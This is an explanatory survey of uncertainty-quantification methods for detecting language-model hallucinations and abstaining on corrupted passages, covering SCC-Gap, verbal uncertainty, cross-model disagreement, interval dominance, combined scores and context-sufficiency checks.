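A direct test would use questions that the models can answer from memory. Each version would answer every question twice under the same instructions, once with a true passage and once with a false one. If disagreement among the versions rose only when the false passage led to a wrong answer, an ensemble would provide information that a single model's entropy lacks. If disagreement stayed equally low with both passages, adding more adapters of the same kind would probably not help.

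## When two signals weaken together, their difference gives no warning

Some detectors compare two measures of confidence and treat a large difference between them as a warning. For example, a model might begin its answer the same way every time but finish it differently, or keep repeating an answer that other models never give. In both cases, one measure is high while the other is low.

This approach can fail because a bad prompt can lower both measures at once. The difference between them may then shrink just as the answer becomes less reliable. Manchingal and colleagues attribute the failure of one of the scores in the first version of their paper to this joint degradation.

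### Token commitment and semantic commitment

The score compares confidence in the first token of an answer with confidence in its meaning. Token commitment uses the probabilities from five adapters. For each token *v*, let L(*v*) be the lowest probability that any adapter gives it and U(*v*) the highest. If *y*\* is the leading token, its commitment is

C_tok = exp(β L(*y*\*)) / [exp(β L(*y*\*)) + Σ exp(β U(*v*))]

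where the sum runs over every other token in the vocabulary. The formula compares the worst case for the leading token with the best case for each of its rivals. The sharpness, β, controls how strongly the score responds to differences between those probabilities.

Semantic commitment, C_sem, is high when sampled answers concentrate on one meaning. Manchingal and colleagues drew sixteen answers per prompt and grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, as they did for one form of semantic entropy. They then combined the two commitments in two ways:

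- SCC = C_tok × C_sem
- SCC-Gap = |C_tok − C_sem|

A low SCC or a high SCC-Gap is supposed to be a warning. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the two scores behave.

| Illustrative prompt | Token commitment | Semantic commitment | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.65 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.25 |

Both commitments fall when the prompt is corrupted. Their product falls from 0.285 to 0.015, as it should. But the gap between them shrinks from 0.65 to 0.25, so a detector that flags large gaps would rate the corrupted prompt as safer than the clean one.

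This happens because the stronger signal starts higher and can drop more. In the example, semantic commitment falls by 0.65 and token commitment by only 0.25, so the gap narrows by 0.40. If corruption halved both commitments, the gap would also halve, and the product would fall to a quarter of its value. The product always falls when both signals fall, but the gap widens only if the weaker signal falls more than the stronger one. A drop from 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.20 and 0.70 would widen it from 0.15 to 0.50, so the gap can still reveal some failures when both signals weaken.

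### The gap's results on corrupted prompts

The next table shows how well SCC-Gap detected corruption in the first version, with a larger gap counted as a warning. The last column shows the AUROC that semantic entropy with embeddings would have if its ranking were reversed.

| Dataset and model | SCC-Gap | Semantic entropy, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| OpenBookQA, Llama | 0.228 | 0.172 |
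| OpenBookQA, Qwen | 0.244 | 0.221 |
| CoQA, Gemma | 0.431 | 0.319 |
| CoQA, Llama | 0.506 | 0.381 |
| CoQA, Qwen | 0.503 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.349 | 0.300 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.447 | 0.353 |

The gap never does meaningfully better than chance. Manchingal and colleagues count five settings in which it moves in the wrong direction, but six of the eight values are below 0.5. Even the highest of those six, 0.447, is about two standard errors below 0.5.

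They explain that corruption weakens both commitments, so the gap between them stays small. But if the gap were equally small on clean and corrupted prompts, the AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.126 means that the clean prompt had the larger gap in about 87% of pairs, so the gap must have shrunk under corruption. The gap was also large overall, since the first version reports an aggregate SCC-Gap of 0.956. Both commitments lie between 0 and 1, so an average gap that large requires one to be close to 1 and the other close to 0.

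### A token term close to zero

The formula suggests that token commitment is the one close to 0. For the corruption tests, the appendix gives a sharpness of β = 1. The formula applies exponentials to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so every exponential lies between 1 and about 2.72. Even a token that no adapter considers possible therefore adds 1 to the denominator. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so its token commitment can't exceed

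2.72 / (2.72 + 255,999) ≈ 0.00001

even when all five adapters are certain of the answer. The limit is about 0.00002 for Llama and Qwen, which have smaller vocabularies. With a sharpness of 10, which Manchingal and colleagues used for a different analysis, the maximum would still be only 0.08 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama. For a certain answer to score 0.5 on Gemma, β would have to be about 12.5.

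If the program followed this formula, SCC-Gap was nearly equal to semantic commitment. Semantic commitment should be high on clean prompts, so a detector that treats a high value as a warning would rank the prompts backwards. This matches the results on OpenBookQA. With Gemma, semantic commitment had an AUROC of 0.878 when a low value counted as the warning, which is equivalent to 0.122 when a high value does. SCC-Gap had an AUROC of 0.126.

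Tied scores could explain the small difference. If all sixteen answers to each of two prompts have the same meaning, the prompts have the same semantic commitment, and the tiny token term decides which has the larger gap. Suppose the lower probability of Gemma's leading token is 0.9 on a clean prompt and 0.2 on a corrupted one. Their token commitments are about 0.0000096 and 0.0000048, so the corrupted prompt has the larger gap by a few millionths. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so this difference counts as much as a large one.

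Ties should matter more on CoQA, where the looser similarity threshold of 0.5 puts most answers in the same group. This would help explain why the gap's AUROC is 9 to 13 points higher than reversed semantic entropy's on CoQA, but only 2 to 6 points higher on OpenBookQA.

This account is an inference from the published formula and settings; Manchingal and colleagues do not report it. A figure caption in the same version describes token commitment differently, as a sigmoid of the margin between the leading token and its rivals. With β = 1 and a margin between −1 and 1, that sigmoid stays between 0.27 and 0.73, so the gap could never exceed 0.73 and an aggregate of 0.956 would be impossible.

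The results are therefore weak evidence about joint degradation. They probably show semantic commitment falling towards a token term that was already near zero, rather than two useful signals falling together. It is still unknown whether a properly scaled gap would detect corruption. Joint degradation remains a realistic concern because, in the later version, a corrupted passage reduces both the share of prompts on which the adapters settle on a first token and the share on which they settle on a meaning.

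The product keeps the information in a very small token term, while the gap loses nearly all of it. Suppose two prompts have the same semantic commitment, and the lower probabilities of their leading tokens are 0.9 and 0.2. One token commitment is about twice the other, so one product is also about twice the other, however small both are.

### Why reversing the score is not a general cure

Treating a small gap as the warning would work better on OpenBookQA than on CoQA. On OpenBookQA, where the original AUROCs are well below 0.5, reversing the score would raise them to 0.874, 0.772 and 0.756. On CoQA, the reversed AUROCs would be 0.569, 0.494 and 0.497, which is no better than guessing for two of the three models. Even the best result, 0.874 for Gemma, is no improvement on semantic commitment alone.

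A reversed gap would also fail on other kinds of prompt. Here are the two invented prompts again, with three more.

| Illustrative prompt | Token commitment | Semantic commitment | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.65 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| Clean, with an obvious answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.00 |
| Clear opening, scattered answers | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.85 |
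| Misleading passage | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.882 | 0.08 |

Reversing the gap gives the easy question the strongest warning and makes the prompt with scattered answers look safest. A small gap can mean that both signals are strong or that both are weak. The gap can't separate these cases in either direction, but the product of the two signals easily can.

But the product fails on the misleading passage, which may strengthen both commitments. The product would then be higher than for the ordinary clean prompt, and the gap would be small. No rule using only these two numbers could distinguish this prompt from an easy question answered correctly.

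A large gap can also have a harmless cause. On TriviaQA with its passage, the later version's adapters almost never agreed on the first token, because one wrote answers in lower case and the others used capitals. When they agreed on a meaning, the answer was usually right. A mismatch detector could therefore flag many correct answers only because the adapters capitalized them differently.

### Harmful requests

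In the first version, Manchingal and colleagues say that SCC-Gap is meant to flag cases where the two signals diverge and can't detect failures the signals share. The signals could plausibly diverge on harmful requests. Refusals tend to start alike, so the first token should be nearly certain, but the rest of the reply could be a flat refusal, a warning or a partial answer.

The appendix reports two tests on harmful prompts but gives an SCC-Gap result for only one. At a sharpness of 1, the gap could not have shown this kind of divergence anyway, because token commitment would have been near zero even if the model were certain of its first token. The later version drops the gap and applies one rule separately to first tokens and to meanings.

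In the later version's test, the Gemma adapters trained on CoQA agreed on how to begin a refusal. The test compared 250 harmful instructions from AdvBench with 250 ordinary ones from Dolly. The table shows how often the adapters agreed firmly enough to settle on a first token, and the base model's average entropy.

| Model | Settled, harmful | Settled, ordinary | Base entropy, harmful | Base entropy, ordinary |
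|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 97.2% | 38.4% | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Llama | 71.6% | 30.4% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Qwen | 33.2% | 22.8% | 0.02 | 0.33 |

Both signals indicate more confidence on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. The adapters settled on refusals, so this confidence was appropriate. Part of the difference may arise because the ordinary instructions often have many acceptable openings.

Unusually low entropy could separate the two groups in this test, but a general detector of harmful requests based on it would also flag any question with one obvious answer. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that agreement among adapters doesn't show whether a model should answer a request.

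### Doubt in the samples and doubt in the wording

A different mismatch occurs when a model's answers vary but none expresses doubt. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared semantic entropy with verbal uncertainty, the amount of doubt in the wording of the answers. They define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability that a listener would give to a claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". To measure it, they had another language model score several sampled answers to each question and averaged the scores.

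With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, many hallucinations combined high semantic entropy with confident wording. Questions that the model consistently declined to answer showed the opposite pattern, because "I don't know" expresses a lot of doubt but semantic entropy is low when every sample is the same refusal. The absolute difference between the two signals would be large in both cases, even though only the first is a hallucination.

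Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by training a logistic regression on the two scores, so the data determined how to weight them. They tested it on TriviaQA, on Natural Questions without passages, and on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying popularity. The table shows the AUROCs for detecting hallucinations and, in the last column, the correlation between the two scores.

| Dataset and model | Semantic | Verbal | Both | Correlation |
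|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.46 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 | 0.57 |
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 | 0.38 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 | 0.24 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.31 |
| PopQA, Llama | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 | 0.05 |
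| PopQA, Mistral | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.15 |
| PopQA, Qwen | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 | 0.08 |

Using both scores always beat using semantic entropy alone, by half a point to 22 points. For each model, the improvement was largest on PopQA, where the two scores were least correlated, and smallest on TriviaQA, where they were most correlated. This makes sense because a second signal adds little if it mostly repeats the first.

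The improvement over the better of the two single scores was much smaller, averaging less than two points. On PopQA with Qwen, verbal uncertainty alone did as well as the combination. The results show that verbal uncertainty adds information, but they don't show that the improvement comes from the mismatch itself, because a logistic regression can add the two scores as well as subtract one from the other.

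Ji and colleagues did use the difference directly when they tried to correct hallucinations. They found a direction in the model's hidden states that controls how much doubt it expresses, and pushed the states along it for answers that their detector had flagged. The strength of the push was semantic uncertainty minus verbal uncertainty, or zero if that was negative. With Llama-3.1-8B, confident hallucinations fell from 23.3% to 19.0% of answers on TriviaQA and from 33.7% to 21.6% on PopQA. The share of correct answers also fell, by 0.7 percentage points on TriviaQA and 2.5 on PopQA.

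A push in a random direction also reduced confident hallucinations, to 20.1% on TriviaQA and 28.8% on PopQA. So about three-quarters of the improvement on TriviaQA, and about 40% on PopQA, didn't depend on the direction for verbal uncertainty.

The main experiments used questions without passages, so they don't show how degraded context affects the two scores. An irrelevant passage might raise both kinds of uncertainty, leaving the difference between them small. That would be less serious here than with SCC-Gap, because users would already see the uncertainty in the answer's wording. A misleading passage could instead lower both, so that neither their difference nor their sum would reveal a problem.

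### Agreement within one model and between models

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* also starts from a difference, but its final score removes the subtraction. The method takes several answers from the model under test and from a group of other models, then measures how similar the answers are in meaning. Let S_self be the average similarity between the model's own answers, and S_cross the average similarity between its answers and those of the group. The three scores are

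- AU = 1 − S_self
- EU = S_self − S_cross
- TU = AU + EU = 1 − S_cross

AU measures how much the model's answers disagree with one another. EU measures how much less they agree with the other models' answers than with one another, and is meant to expose errors that the model repeats. TU is the sum of AU and EU, which cancels the self-agreement term, S_self, so TU depends only on disagreement between models.

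Some invented values show why this matters for degraded inputs.

| Illustrative case | S_self | S_cross | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the models give the same answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| One model repeats an answer the others don't give | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| All the models guess | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

EU works well on the repeated answer, but AU misses it completely. When all the models guess, as they might with an irrelevant passage, both kinds of agreement drop sharply and EU barely rises. TU is high in both cases.

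Similarly, in the paper's results, EU was best at separating wrong answers from right ones when the model's own answers were consistent, and got worse as they became more varied. An irrelevant passage often makes answers more varied, so EU would probably help least when the input contains one.

The paper also tested how well each score would work for deciding which questions to answer. It measured the error rate as the system answered more questions, starting with those it was least uncertain about, and summarised the results as the area under the error-rate curve, where lower is better. These are the averages over five models on five of the ten datasets.

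| Dataset | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| HotpotQA | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| Natural Questions | 0.388 | 0.484 | 0.323 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.609 |

TU had the lowest area on all ten datasets. EU did worse than AU on seven of them, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For this purpose, disagreement between models was therefore more useful than the difference between the two kinds of agreement.

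The main comparison used ten answers for each measure, two from each of five models for TU and ten from one model for AU, so TU's advantage doesn't come from drawing more samples. TU improved the AUROC for error detection most on HotpotQA, by 0.15, and on CoQA, by 0.14. The gains were smaller on tasks such as TruthfulQA, because models can disagree and all be right when a question has several acceptable answers.

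EU worked best on datasets where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. The models then agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. If the models answer different questions correctly, the others' wrong answers raise EU even when the model under test is right. A damaged passage could create a similar problem if only some of the models can still answer from memory.

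None of the paper's main experiments deliberately corrupted an input. Several datasets supply a passage, but the models received it intact. The formulas suggest that TU would handle irrelevant passages better than EU, because only EU subtracts one falling measure from another. If every model copied a misleading passage, neither TU nor EU would detect the error.

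## Deciding whether to answer: thresholds, abstention and combined signals

A good uncertainty score ranks unreliable answers above reliable ones, but a system still needs a threshold above which it declines to answer. Developers often choose this threshold using prompts with intact passages, and AUROC doesn't measure how many corrupted prompts will score below it.

Suppose a score detects corruption with an AUROC of 0.85, and its values follow bell curves of equal width on clean and corrupted prompts. If the threshold lets the system answer 40% of the clean prompts, the system also answers 4% of the corrupted ones. A looser threshold that lets it answer 80% of the clean prompts also lets it answer 27% of the corrupted ones, although the AUROC is the same.

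A threshold that suits one dataset can also be far too strict or too lenient for another. For example, an entropy of 0.6 might come from two capitalizations of one answer on CoQA, but from two competing options on OpenBookQA.

### Interval dominance

In the later version of their paper, Manchingal and colleagues replace the threshold with a comparison between the possible answers. For each answer, they take the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives it, L and U. One answer rules out another if its L is higher than the other's U. The answers that remain are

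D = {*a* : U(*a*) ≥ max L(*b*)}

where the maximum runs over all the answers *b*. If only one answer remains, the system gives it. Otherwise, the system presents the whole set. Decision theorists call this rule interval dominance.

Suppose three adapters give these probabilities for the author of *Middlemarch*.

| | George Eliot | Elizabeth Gaskell | Charlotte Brontë |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
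| Adapter 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Adapter 3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Lower probability | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Upper probability | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Eliot has the largest lower probability, 0.45. That rules out Brontë, whose upper probability is 0.10, but not Gaskell, whose upper probability is 0.50, so the system presents both Eliot and Gaskell. If the third adapter gave Eliot 0.55 and Gaskell 0.40 instead, Eliot's lower probability would be higher than both rivals' upper probabilities, and the system would answer "George Eliot". Eliot's average probability is similar in the two cases, at 0.63 and 0.67.

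This is stricter than requiring every adapter to rank the same answer first. Suppose one adapter gives Eliot, Gaskell and the third author probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.42, 0.20 and 0.38. Both rank Eliot first, but her lower probability of 0.42 is below Gaskell's upper probability of 0.45, so the system doesn't give a single answer. A less cautious rule, called maximality, would choose Eliot because she leads under both adapters and under any weighted average of them.

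Manchingal and colleagues apply interval dominance to the first token and, separately, to the meaning of the whole answer. The first-token version suits multiple-choice questions and doesn't require the model to write anything. For open-ended questions, the method searches for likely answers and uses the adapters to identify which ones mean the same. Each adapter assigns some probability, called the unexplored mass, to answers the search didn't find. Any part of this mass could belong to any of the meanings, so the researchers add all of it to every meaning's upper probability.

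They also require the leading meaning's lower probability to be at least as large as the largest unexplored mass. Suppose the search finds only "George Eliot", with a lower probability of 0.40, and one adapter has an unexplored mass of 0.60. An answer the search missed could have a probability of up to 0.60, so the system declines to give a single answer.

In the CoQA example about Diwali, the first-token rule leaves four possible first tokens: "special", "Special", "food" and "They". The search finds five wordings of the answer, and all the adapters judge them equivalent. These wordings have a combined probability of at least 0.776, which leaves at most 0.224 for everything the search did not explore. The system therefore gives that answer, which is correct.

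Including the unexplored mass makes the system abstain considerably more often. When Manchingal and colleagues left it out, the share of intact CoQA prompts answered rose from 31–48% to 38–66%, depending on the model, and the share of answers that were correct fell from 91–96% to 88–91%. These figures imply that roughly 73–82% of the extra answers were correct, so whether to give them depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

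### How often the system answers

The next table shows how often the system gave a single answer and how often that answer was correct. It counts answers by meaning for CoQA and by first token for OpenBookQA.

| Dataset and model | Answered, intact | Correct, intact | Answered, corrupted | Correct, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama | 40.4% | 95% | 3.6% | 22% |
| CoQA, Gemma | 47.6% | 96% | 3.6% | 33% |
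| CoQA, Qwen | 30.8% | 91% | 7.6% | 32% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama | 86.8% | 96% | 65.2% | 89% |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma | 89.8% | 99% | 70.6% | 96% |
| OpenBookQA, Qwen | 91.6% | 96% | 67.0% | 92% |

On CoQA, the system declined to answer almost every question when the passage was wrong. The adapters spread their probability over many answers, and the average unexplored mass rose from 0.36–0.51 to 0.73–0.88. The few answers the system gave were mostly wrong, but the accuracy figures for Llama and Gemma are based on only nine answers each.

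On OpenBookQA, the system still answered about two-thirds of the questions, and its answers were usually correct. This behavior is suitable for a science quiz but not for a system that must take every answer from a supplied document.

The sets of remaining answers were also much more useful on OpenBookQA than on CoQA. With corrupted evidence, the OpenBookQA sets contained about two of the four options on average and included the correct one for 91 to 95% of the questions. On corrupted CoQA prompts, the sets contained the correct answer only 24 to 28% of the time, so a user who treated one as a complete list of plausible answers would usually be misled.

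Manchingal and colleagues compared the interval dominance rule with ordinary thresholds. They set the threshold for each other method so that it answered the same share of clean prompts as the rule did. On CoQA, thresholding average entropy led to answers on up to 8% of corrupted prompts when the entropy came from the ensemble's averaged distribution, and up to 16% when it came from the single model's. The rule let through fewer corrupted prompts than the ensemble's entropy with Llama and Gemma, but not with Qwen.

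Filtering by semantic entropy let through most of the corrupted prompts. The entropy was zero on most prompts, so the system had to answer all of those or none of them.

The thresholds and the rule were set without using corrupted prompts, so the rule's advantage can't come just from having no threshold. Part of the advantage may arise because the rule uses the meaning of the whole answer, while the two entropy scores use only the first token. The difference is also small in absolute terms. For Gemma, it is 9 corrupted prompts against about 20, out of 250.

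### Does the rule really have no threshold?

The rule has no threshold fitted to data, but in practice it is almost the same as requiring a lower probability of one half. If every adapter assigns an answer a probability above 0.5, less than 0.5 is left for everything else, including the unexplored mass, so no other answer can be more probable and the system always gives that one.

An answer can win with a probability below 0.5 only if the remaining probability is divided among several rivals. For example, it could win with 0.40 if three rivals had 0.20 each. This rarely happened. The rule and a fixed threshold of 0.5 led to different decisions on only nine of 2,250 clean prompts from CoQA and TriviaQA. In all nine, the rule gave an answer and the fixed threshold did not.

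The number of adapters also affects how strict the rule is. Adding an adapter can lower an answer's L or raise its U, but it can't raise L or lower U. So with a fixed list of possible answers, a new adapter can add answers to the remaining set but can't remove any. These results are for Llama on 500 CoQA prompts that Manchingal and colleagues set aside for development.

| Number of adapters | Answered, first-token rule | Answered, meaning rule | Correct, meaning rule |
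|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6% | 43.4% | 90% |
| 3 | 31.4% | 41.6% | 91% |
| 4 | 28.2% | 40.6% | 93% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 40.8% | 92% |

The first-token rule became stricter with every added adapter. The meaning rule doesn't necessarily become stricter, because a new adapter also changes which answers the search finds and how they are grouped. With Gemma, the share of questions answered under this rule rose from 44.8% with two adapters to 53.8% with three, then fell to 48.8% with five.

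The adapters' variety matters as much as their number. Using five nearly identical adapters would make the rule only slightly stricter than using one, while a single badly trained adapter could prevent the system from answering many easy questions. The developer's choice of adapters therefore indirectly determines how often the system answers.

The results on TriviaQA show how much this can matter. The table gives the share of intact questions answered under the meaning rule.

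| TriviaQA | Answered, with passage | Answered, no passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.2% | 32.0% |
| Gemma | 1.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen | 6.4% | 24.4% |

The passage made the adapters' leading answers more accurate but made the system answer far less often. With the passage, Llama's leading answer was correct on 86% of the 250 questions, but the system answered only 3 and withheld more than 200 correct answers. Because the adapters capitalized their answers differently, they spread their probability over more wordings than the search could follow, leaving an average of nearly 0.8 of the probability mass unexplored.

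On TriviaQA, formatting caused the system to answer almost no questions under this rule, so a low answer rate on corrupted prompts is not evidence that it detected the corruption. A lower threshold would have worked better. With a probability threshold of one third, the system answered 7 to 20% of the intact questions, and 98 to 100% of those answers were correct.

### Taking the cost of errors into account

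Manchingal and colleagues also give a version of the rule with an adjustable threshold. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs κ points and declining scores 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

*p* − κ(1 − *p*)

This is at least zero when *p* ≥ κ/(1 + κ). To be cautious, the system uses the answer's lower probability as *p*. The table shows the share of intact CoQA questions that the system then answers, with the accuracy of those answers in brackets.

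| Cost of a wrong answer | Lower probability required | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 54% (93%) | 56% (94%) | 37% (90%) |
| 1 | 0.50 | 40% (95%) | 47% (96%) | 31% (91%) |
| 2 | 0.67 | 28% (97%) | 31% (99%) | 22% (98%) |
| 4 | 0.80 | 16% (100%) | 18% (100%) | 14% (100%) |

This version makes it clear what the developer is choosing, but it still assumes that the lower probability is a safe estimate of the chance of being correct. The corrupted CoQA prompts cast doubt on that assumption. Only 11 of the system's 37 answers to them were correct, although at least half should have been, because almost every answer the system gives has a lower probability of at least one half. At least eight answers would have to have been marked wrongly for the true share to reach half.

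Whether abstention is worthwhile also depends on how often the passages are wrong. These are the average scores per question for Llama on CoQA when a wrong answer loses 1 point, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| | Intact passage | Corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 0.50 | −0.72 |
| Use interval dominance | 0.36 | −0.02 |

If every passage is intact, answering everything scores higher, because three-quarters of the system's answers are correct. Interval dominance scores higher once more than about 16% of the passages are wrong (about 14% for Gemma and 24% for Qwen). If the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 points, abstaining is worthwhile even when all the passages are intact. On TriviaQA, where most answers remain correct with a corrupted passage, answering everything scores higher under a 1-point penalty, however many passages are wrong.

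The meaning rule is also slow. On CoQA, writing out the possible answers takes 7 to 12 seconds per prompt, and comparing their meanings takes another 5 to 12. Drawing sixteen samples for semantic entropy takes 2 to 3 seconds on the same hardware. The first-token rule takes much less compute because it needs only one pass through the model for each adapter.

### Combining several scores

Different scores miss different errors, so another approach is to combine them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) introduced uqlm, a Python toolkit that converts each score to a confidence between 0 and 1, takes a weighted average and flags the answer as a hallucination if the average is below a threshold. The toolkit tunes the weights using a set of marked answers supplied by the user.

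For example, the toolkit can convert semantic entropy to a confidence by dividing it by its highest possible value and subtracting the result from one. If six answers split by meaning into groups of four and two, the entropy is 0.64. The highest possible value, reached when all six differ in meaning, is ln 6, or 1.79, so the confidence is 1 − 0.64/1.79, which is also 0.64. Suppose the average token probability gives a confidence of 0.90, and the tuned weights are 0.7 for the semantic confidence and 0.3 for the token confidence. The combined confidence is then 0.72.

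Bouchard and Chauhan found that combining the scores usually worked better than using any one of them, and that the ranking of the individual scores varied a lot between datasets. This variation is a good reason to tune the weights, but it also suggests that weights tuned on one kind of question may not suit another.

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested such combinations on two Gemini 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using nine datasets covering mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, computer code and long answers. For short answers, they combined 17 scores based on token probabilities, the model's evaluation of its own answer, and agreement between samples. They compared a weighted average with three kinds of trained classifier: logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted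 trees.

| Test | Settings where the best combination beat the best single score |
|---|---|
| Training and testing on the same dataset | 30 of 32 |
| Testing on a different dataset from the same field | 23 of 28 |
| Same dataset, using only scores that need no token probabilities | 19 of 20 |
| Same dataset, using only token probabilities from one answer | 11 of 20 |

Combining scores gives consistent but fairly small gains. On the short-answer datasets, the best combination improved AUROC over the best single score by about 0.03 on average and about 0.07 at most. Combining token probabilities from one answer with each other added little, probably because they mostly measure the same thing.

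Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score using the test questions, which makes it harder for the combinations to beat. A developer wouldn't have that information and might choose a worse score. However, the researchers also report whichever of the four combination methods did best, which gives the combinations some of the same advantage.

The weighted average and logistic regression often needed only 100 to 200 marked answers to reach nearly their best performance, which makes combining scores practical for a small team. Combining scores takes more computation than using a single score, since the researchers drew ten extra answers for each prompt.

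When a combination of signals trained to detect errors on one dataset was tested on another in the same field, such as a different set of mathematics problems, its AUROC fell by at most 0.03. Chauhan and colleagues didn't test transfer between fields, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or between language models. They warn that the losses there could be much larger.

A stable AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a threshold will transfer. On the datasets used for training, the best combination's confidence was close to its accuracy, with an average calibration error of at most 6%, but the transfer results measure only ranking. If every confidence score rose by 0.2 on a harder dataset, the AUROC would be unchanged, but a threshold of 0.7 would let through many more wrong answers.

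None of these tests deliberately degraded the input. A classifier trained on intact prompts learns which scores predict errors on those prompts. With Gemma on OpenBookQA, for example, it would probably give heavy weight to predictive entropy, which detected errors well but barely changed when the evidence was corrupted.

Adding corrupted prompts to the training set might help, and a few hundred labeled answers could be enough. The classifier could still fail on a kind of corruption it wasn't trained on, as Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers mostly did on an unfamiliar type of question. If every uncertainty score is low when a model confidently repeats a false answer, weighting the scores can't help much either. A combination would then need another source of information, such as a direct check on the passage or the answers of other models, which *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model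 Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* uses.

### Checking whether the passage is sufficient

A system can check the passage before considering the model's confidence. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a passage sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the encyclopedia paragraph naming George Eliot and the altered version naming Elizabeth Gaskell are both sufficient, but the paragraph about ocean tides is not.

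A language model judged whether each passage was sufficient to answer its question, using only the question and passage. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. Checking whether the passage contained the reference answer matched the labels in 81%, and a deployed system couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the reference answer.

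This check can catch cases that uncertainty scores miss. If a model receives the passage about tides and answers the question from memory, its entropy may be low even though the passage is insufficient. A system that must rely on its documents can decline to answer for that reason alone.

For other systems, declining to answer whenever the passage is insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the passage was insufficient. Some of these answers came from the model's memory. In other cases, the passage supplied one missing fact, or the model guessed correctly between two possible answers.

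The models also declined less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Extra text can therefore make a model more likely to answer, even if the text doesn't contain the answer.

Joren and colleagues combined sufficiency with the model's own confidence estimate. They trained a logistic regression to predict hallucinations from the two signals, then chose a threshold based on how many questions the system should answer. On HotpotQA, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B when the system answered only those with the lowest predicted risk of hallucination. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when the system answered about 70% of the questions.

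Sufficiency did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and its weight in the logistic regression was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so its confidence estimate was enough to identify most of the errors. Sufficiency seems to help most when the model does reasonably well with sufficient passages and still gets some questions right without them.

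The combined system used a smaller, cheaper judge that read long passages in pieces and counted the whole text as sufficient if any piece was. The judge could therefore wrongly count a text as insufficient when a question needs several facts. For example, if one piece names a novel's author and another gives that author's birthplace, neither piece alone is enough to answer where the novel's author was born.

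Because the judge doesn't depend on the answering model's probabilities, it may transfer better when those probabilities change in unexpected ways. But the logistic regression still has to learn how much weight to give it, and the right weight depends on how well the model can answer from memory. The check also can't detect a plausible falsehood stated in a single passage. A randomly chosen story can pass if it happens to answer a general question such as "Who was killed?"

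Joren and colleagues found that models often hallucinated even when the passage contained enough information to answer the question. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* proposes a measure for such failures. It compares the model's predictive distribution with that of an ideal model answering from the same context, and relates the difference to features missing from the real model's internal states.

### Rewording the input

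Another check is to change the prompt in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ESI*, alter the prompt without changing its meaning and measure how much the model's output varies. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a theoretical justification for using such changes to measure uncertainty. The method needs only one model, so it doesn't require training several adapters.

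*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) separates the uncertainty caused by rewording a question from the uncertainty that remains within each wording. Suppose a model gives "George Eliot" a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.5 for another, with the rest going to "Elizabeth Gaskell". The average of the two distributions has an entropy of 0.61, while their individual entropies average 0.51. The difference, 0.10, is the uncertainty caused by rewording. This is the same calculation as mutual information, with wordings in place of adapters.

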